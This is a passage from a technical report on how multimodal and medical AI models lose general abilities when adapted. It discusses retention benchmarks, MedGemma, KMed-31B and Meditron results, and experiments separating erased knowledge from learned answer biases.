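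| MNIST, projector and LoRA | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 → 7.0 | 68.1 → 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, projector | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 → 31.5 | 68.1 → 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, projector and LoRA | miniImageNet | 14.1 → 17.9 | 28.4 → 6.8 |

In the first row, a loss of 47 points becomes a gain of 13, so the model tuned on digits could evidently still recognize the objects. The last row changes in the opposite direction, perhaps because GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted "dog" for a French bulldog, while the closest-label method had to match "dog" to one of several breeds.

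The CIFAR-100 result depends less on the scoring rule. Its loss after three passes is 25 points by one rule and 23 by the other. Zhai and colleagues attribute the early gain on CIFAR-10 to a better match between image features and words, but the gain shrinks from 7.8 points to 3.0 with closest-label scoring, so much of it may come from learning to reply with a single label.

All these tests used images from the datasets' training portions. This inflates the scores on the dataset used for tuning, but not the drops in score on the others. A more important limit is that the tests cover only object naming, which is a small part of what people use an assistant for.

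### What a retention suite should cover

A retention suite is a collection of held-out benchmarks that testers run before and after adaptation. For a multimodal assistant, it should cover at least five abilities:

| Ability | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| General VQA | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes), ChartQA (charts), MMStar (mixed visual questions) |
| Knowledge without images | MMLU, MMLU-Pro |
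| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH |
| Instruction following | IFEval |
| Refusals | HarmBench for harmful requests, with harmless requests as a control |

The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Studies of multimodal models often test only abilities that involve images. Zhu and colleagues averaged scores on eight held-out benchmarks, including ChartQA, RealWorldQA and MMStar. All eight are image tests, and none measures refusals. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) checks general ability with POPE, MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench, which are also image tests. It is mainly concerned with a different problem, that a model can keep its accuracy but no longer base its answers properly on the image.

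Studies of text-only models also have gaps in what they measure. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) measures general knowledge before and after training on industrial documents, with all 14,042 MMLU questions. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) finds no catastrophic forgetting in clinical language models on German tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. These results provide little evidence about whether the models still follow detailed instructions or refuse harmful requests.

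Thede and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Nine tested factual knowledge, but only two tested instruction following, two tested willingness to answer, and none tested whether a model keeps to its commitments over several turns of a conversation. Their own test suite draws on 28 benchmarks with about 19,300 samples and separates what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They designed it for language models, so developers of multimodal assistants would need to add image tests.

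A broad benchmark suite takes more compute to run, and shortening its tests makes small losses harder to detect. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) uses nine text benchmarks, including IFEval, but takes only 30 questions from each MMLU subject, 1,710 in total. If 20% of the answers change after training, the standard error of the measured drop in accuracy is about 1.1 points with this subset and 0.4 with the full test, so a one-point loss would be detectable only with the full test.

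### What language models lose when they learn to read images

Some forgetting happens before any domain adaptation, when developers turn a language model into a multimodal assistant. *Wings* (2024) uses the term "text-only forgetting" for the decline on requests without images.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, measured it in Qwen2.5-VL, the starting model of several medical assistants. They took out its language model and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model from the same family. As a control, they made the same comparison with a version of the text-only model that had received further training without images. These are the changes in points:

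| Test | Further training on text | Training with images |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | −2.2 | −11.2 |

Of the 541 IFEval prompts, the model trained with images failed 91 that the text-only model had passed, and passed 39 that the text-only model had failed. By the formula above, the standard error of this drop is 2.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For InternVL3.5, a different assistant, the counts were 43 and 33. Its drop of 1.8 points has a standard error of 1.6 and could be due to chance.

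All four tests in the table use strict rules to read the answer. Failed replies included an essay shorter than the required 1,200 words, and "My answer" where the prompt required the phrase "My answer is maybe". Scores on knowledge tests changed much less. Choi and colleagues therefore conclude that the damage is mostly in tasks with exact output rules. They also caution that the text-only model may not be the direct predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the difference could come from other parts of the training.

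Qwen2.5-VL already scores almost ten points lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval. If developers adapted Qwen2.5-VL into a medical assistant and measured forgetting against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they would wrongly attribute that gap to the medical training.

The size of the loss varies with the language model and the ability. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most text tests after visual instruction tuning, with especially large drops on GSM8K. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared three LLaVA models with their original language models on eight text tests. The Mistral-based model got worse on seven, while the two Vicuna-based models mostly stayed level or improved, though they also got worse on GSM8K. All three improved on CommonsenseQA, a test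 of everyday knowledge, possibly because pictures convey some of that knowledge.

Developers can also avoid most of the loss. *NVLM* (2024) notes that the multimodal version of Llama 3 lost no text ability because its language model stayed frozen. *NVLM* instead trained the language model, but mixed in high-quality text data and many math problems with images. One of its models raised its average on four text tests from 79.8 to 84.1. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched models trained with and without visual content from the start, and found that their averages on 15 text tests were close.

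Mixing text into the training data does not protect every ability equally. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) included about 6.5 million text examples, some of them on coding, in its main training stage. The model's coding score still dropped substantially, so NVIDIA added a stage with a million coding examples to recover it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a newer NVIDIA model, scores 77.3 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 78.3 for the language model it is built on. It loses more on coding (68.3 to 63.2) and competition mathematics (89.1 to 82.1), but gains on instruction following (71.5 to 74.2).

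## What released medical models gained and lost

Google has released three generations of MedGemma, a family of medical models whose weights anyone can download. For the first two, it published scores on both general and medical tests, alongside the scores of Gemma 3, the model they were built on. LLaVA-Med and AdaMLLM were released without such a comparison.

### How Google trained the first MedGemma

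*MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes two models, a multimodal assistant with 4 billion weights and a text-only model with 27 billion. The multimodal model went through four steps.

The team started with SigLIP, Gemma 3's vision encoder, which has 400 million parameters. They trained it on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, about 98% of which showed small patches of stained tissue. To preserve its existing performance, they kept SigLIP's original training data in the mix and gave the medical pairs a weight of 2%. At that ratio, one pass through the medical pairs would also include about 1.6 billion general pairs.

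Changing the encoder changed its vectors for ordinary photographs as well as X-rays, so the language model had to adjust. In the second step, the team continued Gemma 3's pretraining on its original mixture of text and images, adding medical images at a weight of 10%, which came to about five passes through those images. They added no medical text because the original mixture was already large and varied. They then chose among the saved versions of the model by their scores on X-ray reports and medical image questions, without considering general ability.

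The third step was distillation, in which a model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability t(v) and the student gives it q(v), the loss at one position is:

L = − Σᵥ t(v) · log q(v)

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only toward the token in the desired answer at each step. With this method, if the teacher gives "liver" a probability of 0.7 and "spleen" 0.3, the student also learns to give "spleen" some probability. The team used the teacher's answers to medical exam and consumer questions, plus 200,000 questions that the teacher wrote.

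The last step was reinforcement fine-tuning, which included medical images. The team had found that it generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, so they used it for all the image training after pretraining.

Google therefore started from a version of Gemma 3 from before its instruction training and repeated that training with medical material added, whereas LLaVA-Med was made by training a finished assistant further. The text-only 27-billion-parameter model skipped the first two steps and had only the distillation and reinforcement learning.

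### Medical gains of the first version

The gains over Gemma 3 were much larger on some tests than on others. These are results for the 4-billion models, with a note on whether Google had used data from the same source in development:

| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain | Source used in development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs) | 14.4 | 64.9 | +50.5 | Yes |
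| PathMCQA (stained tissue) | 37.1 | 69.8 | +32.7 | Yes |
| SLAKE (radiology questions, word overlap) | 40.2 | 72.3 | +32.1 | Yes |
| MedQA (US medical exam, text only) | 50.7 | 64.4 | +13.7 | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 (three chest findings) | 32.0 | 50.1 | +18.1 | No |
| CheXpert (five chest findings) | 32.6 | 48.1 | +15.5 | No |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6 | 14.2 | +2.6 | No |
| MedXpertQA, image questions | 22.3 | 24.4 | +2.1 | No |

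The gains in the first three rows reflect better image reading and familiarity with the datasets. EyePACS has five grades of disease, and Gemma 3 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. A model trained on almost 200,000 images from the same collection learns both what the grades look like and how often each occurs. The two chest X-ray sets are better evidence of improved image reading, since their images were new to MedGemma and the gains still exceed 15 points.

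MedGemma had more trouble with tissue images from outside its training data. Although it had trained on 32.6 million tissue patches, it scored 32.8 on CRC100k, an outside set of such patches. Fine-tuning on CRC100k's training images raised its score to 94.5.

The two models gained 2.6 and 10% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, and the report's summary gives these figures as the range for "medical multimodal question answering" from unfamiliar sources. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature Medicine in October 2026, gives the same range. On MedXpertQA's image questions, the gain was 2.1 points, which is closer to what outside testers found. Choi and colleagues, for example, measured a 0.1-point gain on Korean exam questions with images.

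The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell on one medical subject, college biology, from 77.8% to 70.8%, although the report's discussion describes improvements on all benchmarks. The two scores correspond to 112 and 102 correct answers out of 144, so chance could account for much of the drop.

### Whether general abilities survived

In Google Research's *MedGemma*, the announcement of the first version, the developers write that they took care to retain Gemma's general capabilities throughout training. The summary of the *MedGemma Technical Report* also describes those capabilities as maintained, while the results section mentions "only minor decreases". The scores are:

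| General test | Gemma 3 → MedGemma, 4 billion | Gemma 3 → MedGemma, 27 billion, text only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (12,032 text questions) | 43.6 → 39.1 | 67.5 → 60.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (6,400 text questions in several languages) | 54.5 → 55.5 | 75.1 → 74.5 |
| MMMU (900 college questions with images) | 48.8 → 47.3 | not applicable |

The drops on MMLU-Pro are 4.5 and 7.3 points, each about a tenth of the starting score. They are too large to be due to the choice of questions, because the standard error of a difference on N questions cannot exceed 1/√N, which is 0.9 points here. The 1.5-point drop on MMMU amounts to about 14 questions and could easily be chance, as could the changes on Global MMLU Lite.

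"Maintained" is therefore accurate for two of the three tests but not for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro questions have more answer options and need longer reasoning than the original MMLU questions, so the difference may arise because the training weakened reasoning more than recall. Test conditions may also have contributed, since Google took the Gemma 3 scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning both models side by side.

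The 27-billion-parameter model lost more general ability than the smaller one, even though it had less medical training and none with images. The drop must have come from distillation and reinforcement learning, or from a difference in testing. The 2% and 10% weights applied to the two steps it skipped, so they could not have prevented the drop.

The developers suggest that MedGemma is suitable for uses that need instruction following because the decreases are small, but all three tests consist of exam questions and don't measure instruction following or refusals. The only related observation is that the 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma both failed to reliably follow the system instructions of AgentClinic, a simulated clinic in which the model questions a patient and orders tests.

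### MedGemma 1.5: new kinds of images and a larger loss

*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second 4-billion-parameter model, trained for larger inputs. It can process a CT or MRI scan as up to 85 slices, or a pathology slide as up to 126 patches. Each image becomes 256 vectors, so an 85-slice scan takes up 21,760 positions in the model's input.

The team froze the medical encoder from the first version and trained only the language model. They again mixed Gemma's original text and images with medical data, which now included about 606,000 chest X-rays from India, 283,000 CT studies, 168,000 MRI studies and 336,000 pathology slides. For distillation, they added specialist teachers they had trained on CT, MRI and tissue images, and they then applied reinforcement learning.

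The results on the older tests are mixed:

| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 14.4 | 64.9 | 76.8 |
| MedQA | 50.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 68.4 | 73.4 | 67.6 |
| VQA-RAD (word overlap) | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| SLAKE (word overlap) | 40.2 | 72.3 | 59.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.6 | 39.1 | 33.8 |

MedGemma 1.5 scored 12.5 points lower than MedGemma 1 on SLAKE. It also scored lower on VQA-RAD, and the developers call both drops minor. Part of the SLAKE drop may come from how the models were tested. The developers changed the prompts for MedGemma 1.5, which could now reason before giving its final answer, while the scores for MedGemma 1 are the same as in the 2025 report. They also note that SLAKE is scored by word overlap and that its reference answers follow no standard form. MedGemma 1 was trained on SLAKE answers,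 so it may simply have matched their wording better.

Some of MedGemma 1.5's 4.7-point gain on MedQA may also come from a test setting rather than from the training. For MedQA and the other medical text tests, the team switched on a mode that makes the model think before answering.

The clearest loss is on MMLU-Pro, where MedGemma 1.5 scores 9.8 points below Gemma 3, a drop of more than a fifth. In an appendix, the developers attribute the drop to the intensive training that a model of this size needs to specialize in images, and they consider it acceptable given the medical gains. Their explanation is plausible for MedGemma 1.5, but it cannot explain the losses across the whole family, because the first 27-billion-parameter model was larger, had no image training and still lost 7.3 points. MMLU-Pro is the only general test with a published score for MedGemma 1.5, so its performance on everyday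 images is unknown.

### A hidden loss in the first version

The second report also contains evidence about the first MedGemma that the 2025 tests had missed. One of the new tasks was to read images of laboratory reports and write out every test as a structured list, with its name, result, unit and several other fields. The scores are F1:

| Set of laboratory reports | Gemma 3, 4 billion | MedGemma 1, 4 billion | MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | MedGemma 1, 27 billion |
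|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 2 (170 reports) | 84 | 78 | 91 | 93 | 76 |
| Dataset 3 (702 reports) | 61 | 50 | 71 | 74 | 66 |
| Dataset 4 (56 artificial reports) | 41 | 25 | 64 | 52 | 5 |
| Mendeley (14 images) | 83 | 85 | 85 | 89 | 69 |

The first MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 in seven of the eight comparisons. On the artificial reports, the 27-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52 to 5. This model is a multimodal version that Google released alongside the text-only one.

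Reading a document and filling in a prescribed format is a general skill, even when the subject is medical. Training on X-rays and exam questions did not exercise it. When the team added laboratory reports to the training data, the 4-billion-parameter model overtook Gemma 3 on the three larger sets. A developer who tests only with medical questions can therefore miss the loss of a general skill that matters in a hospital.

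The scores do not show whether the models misread the reports or wrote lists that the scoring software could not use. A score of 5 from a model that reaches 76 on similar documents suggests a problem with the output format. The prompts may also have disadvantaged the first version, since the team had optimized them for MedGemma 1.5.

### How MedGemma 1.5 compares with a large general model

Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model:

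| Test | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, text and images | 26.4 | 74.4 |
| MedQA | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Skin conditions, four options | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| CT scans, yes/no questions | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| MRI scans, yes/no questions | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Stained tissue (PathMCQA) | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | 76.8 | 63.4 |

The general model is far ahead on questions that need medical knowledge and reasoning. The small specialist leads on tissue images, retinal photographs and MRI scans, but Google had trained it on data from the same sources as the test data for all three. Its lead is an advantage for a clinic that needs to grade retinal photographs on its own computers, though it is less certain to hold for photographs from another clinic's cameras.

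MedGemma 1.5's largest lead, in writing the diagnosis from a pathology slide, is its least convincing. It scored 49.4, compared with 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.3 for Gemma 3. The test measures word overlap with the original hospital report, and Google had used reinforcement learning to reward the model for this same overlap on reports from the same collection.

*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), an outside test, compared five models on seven radiology tasks. MedGemma 1.5 was the best at ranking images by how badly patient movement had blurred them, scoring 0.821, while the other four scored between 0.589 and 0.709 (0.5 is guessing). But when MedGemma had to choose a category, its answers collapsed onto a single one, so its decisions did not reflect the useful information it had about the images.

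Google warns in its *MedGemma 1.5 model card* that its training may have made the model more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact prompt. Google also says it has not evaluated or optimized the model for multi-turn conversations.

### MedGemma 2

Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as Google's most advanced open model for health AI, for use on servers or offline devices. MedGemma is now built on Gemma 4. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion weights and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. The smaller, E4B, runs on phones and laptops.

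The main new ability is calling tools. The model can write database queries to retrieve a patient's history, or write code that computes a clinical score. 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, gives Google's results for both sizes next to those of Gemma 4:

| Test | Gemma 4 → MedGemma 2, larger | Gemma 4 → MedGemma 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|
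| MedAgentBench (record searches, calculations and orders in several steps) | 81.3 → 86.3 | 48.7 → 53.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified (clinical formulas) | 66.2 → 72.8 | 37.9 → 59.1 |

According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small model answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. Some of that gain may come from the change in base model from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

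Neither Faisal nor 自由時報 gives a score for MedGemma 2 on MMLU-Pro, instruction following or everyday images, so there is little to report about its general abilities. The MedAgentBench result offers some indirect reassurance, because the tasks require a model to follow a procedure over several steps, and both sizes did this better than Gemma 4. But the benchmark doesn't measure broad knowledge, some of which the first two generations lost. The small model lost 4.5 points in the first generation and 9.8 in the second, so a developer who needs that knowledge has good reason to test for it before switching from Gemma 4.

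### KMed-31B: specialists combined into one model

KMed-31B is a medical language model from November 2026 that the South Korean company NAVER developed from the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. NAVER trained it only on text and screened out exam questions that depended on a missing image, so it provides no evidence about medical image reading. However, its general scores changed much less than MedGemma's.

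Training a model for one medical task can make it worse at another. When the developers fine-tuned Gemma 4 on consultation dialogues, it became better at health conversations but worse at two sets of difficult medical questions, even though the training data also included multiple-choice questions. They therefore trained four specialists separately, for open exam questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis and consultations. They trained the first three by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program could check. The consultation specialist was first fine-tuned on 50,000 consultations, then trained with rewards from a model that graded its replies against a list of criteria.

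To combine them, the team had a fresh copy of Gemma 4 write its own answers. For each token x in an answer, the specialist for that kind of task provided a signal:

signal(x) = log p(x | specialist) − log p(x | reference)

The reference is Gemma 4 before its instruction training. If the specialist gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the word more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero. Using text it would write itself, the student learns what training added to each specialist.

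On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, KMed-31B scored 41.87 and Gemma 4 scored 22.95 when both answered without a thinking phase. With thinking, they scored 51.48 and 23.80. KMed-31B kept or slightly improved its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests.

On general tests, the model lost 2.71 points on IFEval, or about 15 of 541 prompts. It gained 3.20 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or about six of 198 questions. Both changes are small for the size of the tests. These results don't show a broad loss of ability, though two tests cannot rule one out.

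### Fully Open Meditron: recovering a loss with general data

Most medical models are released without their training data, which makes it hard to find out why a model lost an ability. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) released the data, code and weights of a family of medical language models. These models, too, handle only text.

The training set combines eight public collections of medical questions with three sets written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model. One of these draws on 46,469 clinical guidelines. Four physicians reviewed the prompts and a sample of the output. For questions with a known answer, the model tried up to eight times until its answer matched. The team also removed material that overlapped with its tests, including the general ones.

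They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on five models whose training data is public, and on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for comparison with MedGemma. The largest of the five, Apertus-70B, rose from 47.2% to 53.8% on the medical tests. A language model judge rated the adapted Gemma 3 above MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons, and the adapted Gemma 3 scored 58% on HealthBench, against 55.9% for MedGemma. Reaching this level on medical text evidently did not require Google's proprietary data or its more elaborate training.

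Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested for forgetting with MMLU-Pro, IFEval and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Training on medical data alone lowered general performance, but a mix with 10% general instruction data recovered most of the loss. This is the most practical result among these releases, because general instruction sets are free and making them a tenth of the data adds little to the cost.

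### What the recipes share

Meditron's training mix was 10% general data and 90% medical data, while MedGemma's continued pretraining used the reverse proportions. The mixes probably differ because Google had altered the vision encoder and needed the language model to relearn how to process every kind of image, whereas Meditron's developers were adjusting finished language models that processed only text.

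Most developers also cannot use Google's approach, because it depends on Gemma 3's original training mixture, which, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues note, Google has not released. An outside team can only substitute other general data or start from a model whose training data is public, such as Apertus.

MedGemma and Meditron both use replay, but KMed-31B's medical training included no general tasks. Much of the training for both KMed-31B and MedGemma relied on a teacher's probabilities or on rewards for the model's own answers, instead of fixed texts to copy. This may help preserve old abilities, but MedGemma's MMLU-Pro score still fell. None of the MedGemma reports compares otherwise identical models with and without general data, so the published scores cannot show how much worse the losses would have been without it.

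Of the models here, only the first small MedGemma has a published comparison with its starting model on a general image test, MMMU, where it scored 1.5 points lower. For the other multimodal versions, the evidence of forgetting comes from text questions and laboratory reports, even though they were adapted mainly for images.

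## Lost knowledge or a changed habit of answering

When an adapted model fails a question that its starting model answered correctly, training may have overwritten the weights that stored the ability. Or the model may still have the ability but have learned an answer bias, a habit of giving the kind of answer it was trained to give regardless of the question. A little further training can restore an ability hidden by answer bias, but a developer has to teach an overwritten one again.

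The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Erased ability | Hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong answers | They have the right form and the wrong content | They resemble the answers in the new training data |
| Training on an unrelated task with varied answers | The score stays low | The score rises |
| Retraining on half of the old facts | The other half stays lost | The other half returns too |

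*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes the retraining test on a text-only model. The model's accuracy on a set of facts fell from almost perfect to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on a new task. The researchers doubted that knowledge could disappear so fast, so they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. They expected a score near zero if the knowledge was gone and near 100% if it remained. They concluded from the results that it remained.

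### Five skills in sequence

Zhu and colleagues examined the question by teaching each of their multimodal assistants five skills in sequence: naming bird species, counting objects, answering pathology questions, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. The training sets held 107,910 examples, and no stage repeated examples from an earlier one. After each stage, the team tested the assistant on eight held-out benchmarks covering diagrams, charts, documents, science questions and everyday scenes.

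Their main model was LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA with a 7-billion-weight language model. They taught it the skills in three different orders, each time training only some of its parts. The starting model averaged 43.9 on the five skills and 76.4 on the held-out benchmarks. In the table, the gain is the improvement on each skill directly after its own training, and the held-out change covers the whole sequence:

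| Part trained | Gain on new skills | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP, all three matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP, gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention, all four matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention without its output matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −1.3 |

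The loss of 23.3 points is an average over three quite different sequences. When the whole language model was trained in the sequence given above, it lost 9.5 points, so the average loss in the other two must have been about 30. One of them ended with counting, the most harmful skill, so no later stage could undo the damage.

Training on a single skill did much less harm. When the team trained the language model on one skill at a time, starting from the original model each time, held-out scores fell by an average of 2.8 points. They fell by 7.7 points after training on counting, but by only 0.7 after training on the pathology questions, which raised the pathology score by 26.8. One round of training on a medical question set can therefore be almost harmless, at least on image benchmarks like these.

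### What the attention and MLP matrices do

Each layer of the language model has two blocks. The first, attention, lets a position in the sequence draw on other positions, as when the model links the word "boots" in a question to the image patches that show boots. Its query and key matrices determine which positions to draw on, its value matrix determines what to take from them, and its output matrix adds the result to the model's running state.

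The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. For an input x it computes:

MLP(x) = W_down( φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here φ is a function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect features, such as the presence of several similar objects. The down matrix turns these features into a vector that is added to the running state and makes some words more likely as the next token.

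With the down matrix frozen, training can still change when a feature becomes active, but it can't change what an active feature adds to the running state. Zhu and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from lowering its loss on counting questions by making number words more likely everywhere instead of counting better.

The smaller number of trainable weights does not explain the result. Training the vision encoder, which has about 0.4 billion weights, caused five times the held-out loss of training the gate and up matrices, which have 3.8 billion.

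The other two model families, each tested with one task order, followed a similar pattern. Training the whole language model lowered the held-out average by 35.9 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 24.6 for Qwen2.5-VL. Training only the attention matrices lowered LLaVA-NeXT's average by 7.7 points and raised Qwen2.5-VL's by 0.6. Training only the gate and up matrices lowered the averages by 8.7 and 4.6 points, respectively. Selective training thus reduced forgetting in all three families, but LLaVA-NeXT still lost about eight points, which is substantial.

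### Counting number words in captions

If counting lessons create a habit of producing numbers, the habit should appear in tasks that have nothing to do with counting. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had the model caption the same 100 images at several points during its counting training. They measured how strongly it leaned toward 38 number tokens, such as "2", "three" and "Twenty". For a caption of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, with C as the set of number tokens, the measure is:

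number bias = (1/n) Σⱼ max p(v | image, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), with the maximum over all v in C

The reported bias is the average over the 100 captions. For example, if the model writes "There are 2 boots" and the most likely number token has a probability of 0.02, 0.04, 0.90 and 0.04 at the four positions, the bias of that caption is the average of those probabilities, 0.25.

The bias rose sharply when the team trained the whole language model or the whole MLP, and stayed near its original level when they trained only the attention matrices. Across training steps and methods, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.84. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the models by number bias also orders them exactly by forgetting.)

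The captions show the changed habit of answering. The starting model described one photograph as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After training on counting, the version with a fully trained MLP wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognized the boots and their colours. The mistake resembles the wrong labels in the EMT tests.

By itself, the correlation between bias and forgetting is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Both grow during training, and within a single run, forgetting would correlate with anything else that does. The comparison between methods is more convincing, because the model with trained attention matrices learned to count without developing a habit of answering with numbers or getting worse on held-out tasks.

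The order of the research also supports the explanation. The researchers report that they proposed the answer bias after noticing that lost scores recovered, and then predicted that number words would spread and that freezing the down matrix would limit forgetting. Both predictions held. Most of the change in the output came from the last four or five of the 28 layers. Training only the first 23 layers taught the skills about as well as training all of them and avoided much of the drop seen after training on counting.

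### Scores that came back

The strongest evidence for hidden abilities is that they returned without practice. These are the held-out averages after each stage when the team trained the whole language model:

| After training on | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 76.4 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Birds | 76.3 | 50.2 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 66.4 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
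| Pathology | 74.3 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| Text in photographs | 74.1 | 53.3 | 67.6 |
| Clocks | 66.9 | 23.9 | 53.2 |

All three averages fell after training on counting and rose after training on pathology questions. Pathology questions can't teach a model to read charts or science diagrams, so most of the recovered ability must have survived the counting stage. In LLaVA-OneVision, the number bias also shrank as the scores recovered. The pathology answers are more varied than counts, and the model again described the boots as "A pair of grey and orange knitted boots".

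Bird naming in Qwen2.5-VL is an even clearer case. The model scored 81.4% before fine-tuning and 93.8% after training on birds. After training on counting, it scored 0.0%, below the roughly 3% expected from guessing among the 32 options. With no further bird training, its score then rose to 64.4% after pathology, 67.6% after text reading and 91.5% after clocks. The final score is well above the original 81.4%, so even the newly learned knowledge of birds had survived.

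Qwen2.5-VL's collapse was an extreme case. The team used a learning rate four times as high as for LLaVA-OneVision, and training on counting lowered even the counting score, from 55.8% to 47.0%. The run is weak evidence of how much ability a model would lose under a careful developer, but it shows that a model can score zero on a task while keeping the underlying ability almost intact.

However, LLaVA-OneVision recovered only partly, remaining two points below its level before the counting stage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the pathology questions introduced another, milder bias. A small loss of knowledge would produce the same scores, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

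### Distillation, LoRA and weight averaging

If most of the damage is a shift in the output, then keeping the output close to the earlier model's should prevent it. Distillation does this directly. Before each stage, Zhu and colleagues froze a copy of the model, then penalized the KL divergence between the copy's token probabilities and those of the model in training. They computed the penalty on the new examples, so the method needs no old data.

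They also tried weight averaging, which mixes the original and the tuned weights, and LoRA. All three methods changed only the MLP. The scores after the five skills, in the order of the previous table, were:

| Method | Five skills | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| Whole MLP, no protection | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Gate and up matrices only | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Attention matrices only | 66.6 | 76.5 |
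| Whole MLP with distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Whole MLP with weight averaging | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 |

Distillation and weight averaging protected the held-out scores almost as well as selective training. The methods differ by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to rank them. Distillation needs a second copy of the model, which slowed training to 0.81 examples per second, compared with 1.45 when training the gate and up matrices. For weight averaging, the team used 30% of the tuned weights and 70% of the original ones, the best of five proportions it tried, and a developer would have to repeat that search.

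LoRA learned less than the other methods but still lost 4.2 points. Training only a few weights does not by itself prevent an output shift, because the small matrices LoRA adds can also make the model more likely to give the kind of answer it was trained on.

The success of distillation fits the answer-bias account but doesn't prove it. Training the model to keep its old outputs also limits how much its weights can change, which would protect stored knowledge.

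### The same questions in four answer formats

Habits of answering include format as well as number words. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAM*, isolated the effect of format by writing the same multiple-choice questions about scientific figures in four forms. Depending on the form, the model had to reply with the letter of the correct option, the option's full text, a short answer without seeing any options, or "yes" or "no" to indicate which of two statements was correct. They used LoRA to train LLaVA-1.5 on one form at a time and tested it on all four.

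Training on any one form of answer severely lowered the scores on the others. Many of the wrong answers had the correct content but were in the wrong form. New subject matter can't explain this loss, because the images and the correct content were the same for every form.

The interference was also uneven. When the team trained the model on the answer forms one after another, the strict forms (letters and yes/no) were disrupted most, while short answers held up better. Training on letters helped the model reply with an option's full text, but training on full text badly disrupted its use of letters. A medical question set with free-text answers could lower an assistant's multiple-choice scores in the same way.

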